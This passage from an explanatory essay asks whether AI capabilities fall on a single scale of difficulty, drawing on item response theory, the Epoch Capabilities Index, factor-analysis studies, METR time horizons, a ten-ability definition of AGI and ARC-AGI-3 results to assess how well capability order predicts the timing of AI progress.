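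So a missing ability can count heavily against general intelligence being near. Even if AI's chance of reaching the milestone by another route were 0.8 instead of 0.3, failure would lower the estimate from 20 to 11 per cent, while success would raise it by only two points.

But these results depend on the 0.9, which assumes that a system close to general intelligence would almost certainly have the ability. If such a system had only a 50 per cent chance of having it, failure would lower the estimate from 20 to 15 per cent in the original example. GPT-4o's results on CoreCognition give one reason to doubt the 0.9 for some early abilities, since the model did far better on questions about tools than on those about object permanence.

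A gap may also be easy to close. Scores on the *Baby Vision* puzzles rose sharply within months, so failure at those puzzles was probably not a deep obstacle, or at least not a lasting one. General-purpose home robots are a better candidate for a deep obstacle, since people have worked on them for decades and Brooks still knows of no convincing demonstration. A forecaster can therefore learn more about obstacles from how an ability responds to more data, better tools and sustained effort than from the age at which babies acquire it.

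Even if AI faces a real obstacle, it may not have far to go. A child who lacks an early ability usually lacks the later ones too, but an AI system may already have most of them. If a system could already write, program and plan, and lacked only a cat-like understanding of the physical world, then gaining that understanding might take it from below a cat to roughly human level in one step. So even if LeCun is right that AI will reach the level of a cat before that of a human, the interval between them could be very short.

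## Do AI capabilities fall on a single scale of their own?

The order in which children and animals acquire capabilities is a poor guide to the order in which AI systems do, but AI systems could still have a regular order of their own. In the simplest case, each system has a single level of general ability and each task has a single level of difficulty. All systems would then pass the same tasks in the same order as they improved, and a forecaster could use that order instead of the human one.

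### One scale implies one order

The formula that Tan and colleagues used to compare models with children comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the gap between a test-taker's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, δ. Here are the chances for three invented models on three invented tasks:

| | Easy task (δ = −1) | Medium task (δ = 0) | Hard task (δ = 2) |
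|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (θ = 0) | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Middling model (θ = 1) | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Strong model (θ = 3) | 98% | 95% | 73% |

All models have the same easiest task and the same hardest task. A model reaches 50 per cent on a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, so models pass the tasks in order of difficulty as they improve. If this formula held for all AI systems, anyone who knew a system's ability could predict which tasks it would pass next.

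Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* plots five questions in this way, as parallel S-shaped curves that never cross, with the hardest question furthest to the right. Real tests often need a second number for each task, the slope α, which multiplies θ − δ and sets how sharply success rises with ability. Suppose task X has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.5, while task Y has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 3. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, models pass X first, at an ability of 0, and Y at 1. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, they pass Y first, at about 1.7, and X at about 4.4. The order of tasks can therefore depend on the pass mark, even when a single scale measures ability.

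### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the version with slopes in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while. GPT-2 and much better early models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models get nearly everything right on older tests. But many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and this overlap lets Epoch put easy and hard tests on one scale.

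In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at zero, then adjusted these numbers and the slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 is at about 126, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the example of a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142, which scores 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath. The scale implies that other models should also reach 50 per cent on the competition before they do so on FrontierMath.

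The fit is good for such a simple model. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71 per cent of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40, 81 per cent. But some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A single order can't fit both companies' models if one company's pass a programming test before an image test and the other's pass the image test first.

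Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores, finding the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight. The second accounted for only slightly more than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at multistep computer tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

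A single index can also rank models well without measuring the distance between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index's intervals to those of IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. Stretching part of the scale would keep the tasks in the same order but change any trend that a forecaster drew through the scores. The trend has not been constant either, since the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

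### One factor or eight?

Factor analysis is another way to look for a single scale. It estimates how many underlying abilities would explain why models that do well on one test also do well on others. Researchers have found from one to eight.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found that three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Larger models tended to score higher on all three. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling. If the training caused this, it improved one ability and worsened another, which can't happen if both lie on a single scale. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor structure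 fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors hardly changed when the team removed 30 per cent of the models at random. However, the team assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which tends to split an ability that helps with every task among several factors. Some of the eight factors are also weak. A loading measures how closely a task follows a factor, normally up to a maximum of 1, and no task had a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgment.

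More recent studies of larger groups of models mostly find one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard and found that the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation among 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Only one factor was larger than random data would produce. One model can appear in several configurations, such as with more or less time to reason.

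The order of capabilities can vary between models even if a single general factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in their benchmark scores. Suppose each score is the sum of this general factor and a part specific to the benchmark, which accounts for the other 25 per cent. If the pass mark on one benchmark is half a standard deviation harder than on another, the harder one will still be easier for about 24 per cent of models. If it is two standard deviations harder, this will be true of only about 0.2 per cent. A single strong factor therefore predicts the order of tasks well when their difficulty differs greatly and badly when it is similar. Similarly, the order of copying and multistep arithmetic is probably the same across training runs, but the order of two kinds of translation probably is not.

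Zhu also checked whether the leftover variation was just noise, by predicting scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multistep tool use, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The gain was small but larger than chance would explain. However, it disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. So a model's strengths and weaknesses contain some information that its average score leaves out.

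### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The correlation is almost as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same one (0.79). Models could rank similarly across benchmarks just because some models are larger or newer than others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that a benchmark with scattered results from many years will show inflated correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

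Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for model size. Human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, so methods developed for people don't account for it. Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 75 to 60 per cent, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero.

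Newer models are better at many things, so the general factor is real even if it reflects model size and release date. But size and date don't settle what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, all tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and take separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

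In the deep world, forecasters should expect the order of difficulty to hold for future systems too. In the contingent world, the order partly reflects what companies chose to work on, so it could change when their priorities do. The Claude-like profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics.

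### Easy for people, hard for models

A single scale of difficulty for models need not match what people find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They ranked the questions by how hard people find them, using measures such as the number of carries in a sum.

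Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for models too. But even the largest models made mistakes on easy questions, and larger size helped more on hard questions than on easy ones. The researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for people to trust the models' answers without checking them.

In item response theory, a shallow slope would produce this pattern. A test-taker whose ability is four units above a task's difficulty succeeds 98 per cent of the time if the slope is 1, but only 88 per cent of the time if it is 0.5. A system with a shallow slope can therefore pass a hard milestone while still failing easy ones fairly often. Passing the hard milestone is weaker evidence that the system can pass the easy ones than it would be for a child.

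The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still differ from people in which tasks are easy for them. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (late August 2026) adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to Epoch AI's data. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in the first ARC-AGI benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, skilled people without specialist training score 22 per cent, slightly below chance. The best model scores 95 per cent.

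The analysis could put people and models on one scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. It then used four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles, and no single scale can produce both results.

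The four scales are provisional, because only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as average adults at everything, repeated runs of the analysis produced different scales. Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently, though the best models were still below the average adult on abstract puzzles in those four.

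In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each one requires, and estimated the level of each demand that a model could handle. These profiles predicted well which unfamiliar questions a model would answer correctly. This approach ranks questions by difficulty within each kind of demand rather than on a single overall scale.

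### Ranking tasks by how long they take people

Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, so its order of tasks describes past results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets the order in advance, ranking tasks by how long they take people with the relevant skills. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures the model's ability and task length measures difficulty, with each doubling in length counting as an equal step in difficulty.

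| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction to METR's method in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

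Longer tasks are generally harder for models, which is evidence of a regular order because success could have been unrelated to how long tasks take people. The horizon also agrees well with Epoch AI's index. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon. Their formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. However, this agreement concerns the ranking of models, and it would be high even if the two methods ranked some tasks differently.

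Human time is a much worse guide to how hard tasks are for AI when the tasks differ in kind. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that time horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Following one line through a tangle takes a person a few seconds, yet in January 2026 most models could hardly do it. A single ranking by human time would have placed that task as far easier than programming tasks the same models could complete.

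METR is running out of tasks at the top of the range. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set, so the value for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. It also said its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. To extend the scale, METR would need many more tasks that take people days or weeks, and would have to pay skilled people to complete enough of them to know how long they take.

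### Scoring abilities separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores ten abilities separately, each out of ten points. The abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
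|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are the paper's own scores, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old. The total more than doubled between the two models, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. Neither model could store lasting memories of new experiences, which even babies can do to some extent.

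The profile shows abilities that every model lacks. A factor analysis would miss them because it depends on differences between test-takers, and there are no differences if every model scores zero. Scores on a general scale built from the usual benchmarks could therefore keep rising for years while every model lacked the same ability. The human theory can miss abilities for a similar reason, since it comes largely from studies of how people differ. Nearly every adult has object permanence, for example, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not list it as a separate ability.

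The total is less informative than the profile. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent, but it could not learn a job from one week to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and the scoring doesn't imply that each point takes the same amount of work. A rise from 27 to 57 in about two and a half years therefore doesn't mean the remaining 43 points will take another three or four years.

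### Mapping what depends on what

A profile shows which abilities are missing but not which of them hold back others. To find out, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) proposed in *Artificial Canaries* to ask experts which milestones lie between current AI and some important outcome, such as human-level AI. The experts would then draw arrows from each milestone to those it helps make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", an early warning that several other advances may follow.

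A trial map based on interviews with experts included flexible memory as a candidate canary, or early warning sign. Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. If the map is right, a breakthrough in memory would matter more than an equal gain on a test with no arrows leading from it.

Such a map doesn't need a single scale. Two milestones with no path between them can come in either order, so the map makes fewer predictions than a ranking does, but each prediction is easier to justify. Researchers can also find errors in the map. If a system passes the later of two connected milestones without passing the earlier one, the earlier one was not strictly necessary. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and writing but no points for storing memories, so an arrow from memory storage to either of those could only mean that memory storage helps, not that it is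 required.

The arrows still rest on expert opinion, and experts tend to think of the routes that people take. An AI agent can write notes to a file and read them back later, which partly makes up for its lack of lasting memory. Unless the map includes such substitutes, a forecaster could wait for a canary that never appears while AI systems reach the later milestones by another route. Researchers could test individual arrows by training models, as the *Skill-it!* experiments did for narrow skills, but this would be expensive for large models.

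### A known order at an unexpected speed

Even a correct prediction of the order in which AI systems acquire capabilities may reveal little about when they will acquire them, as the ARC-AGI benchmarks show. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmarks and has made three versions, each harder for AI than the last. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

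When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, AI had almost mastered the first version, and the best score on the third was about 0.5 per cent. The order of difficulty was obvious, but it didn't indicate whether AI would take months or years to master the third version. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. If the pass mark had been 80 per cent, the model would have both failed and passed on the same day, depending on the software.

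Item response theory offers one explanation for the sudden rise. If the slope is 1, a score of 0.5 per cent corresponds to an ability about 5.3 units below the difficulty of the test. Improving by three units would raise the score only to about 9 per cent, but three more would raise it to about 67 per cent. On this scale, the best score rose by about 1.1 units a month from March to July and about 1 unit a month from July to September. Progress may therefore have been fairly steady, with most of the early improvement barely changing the percentage score. This is only a rough reading of three results from different models, and the ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how efficiently a system plays.

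From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI's index of general capabilities rose by about 16 points a year, close to its rate since 2024. A forecaster who knew the order of the three benchmarks and predicted the index correctly could still have been wrong by years about ARC-AGI-3, because nobody could tell how difficult it was while every model scored close to zero. Ho and colleagues had noticed this problem with new benchmarks and thought their method probably overestimated how hard the newest ones were.
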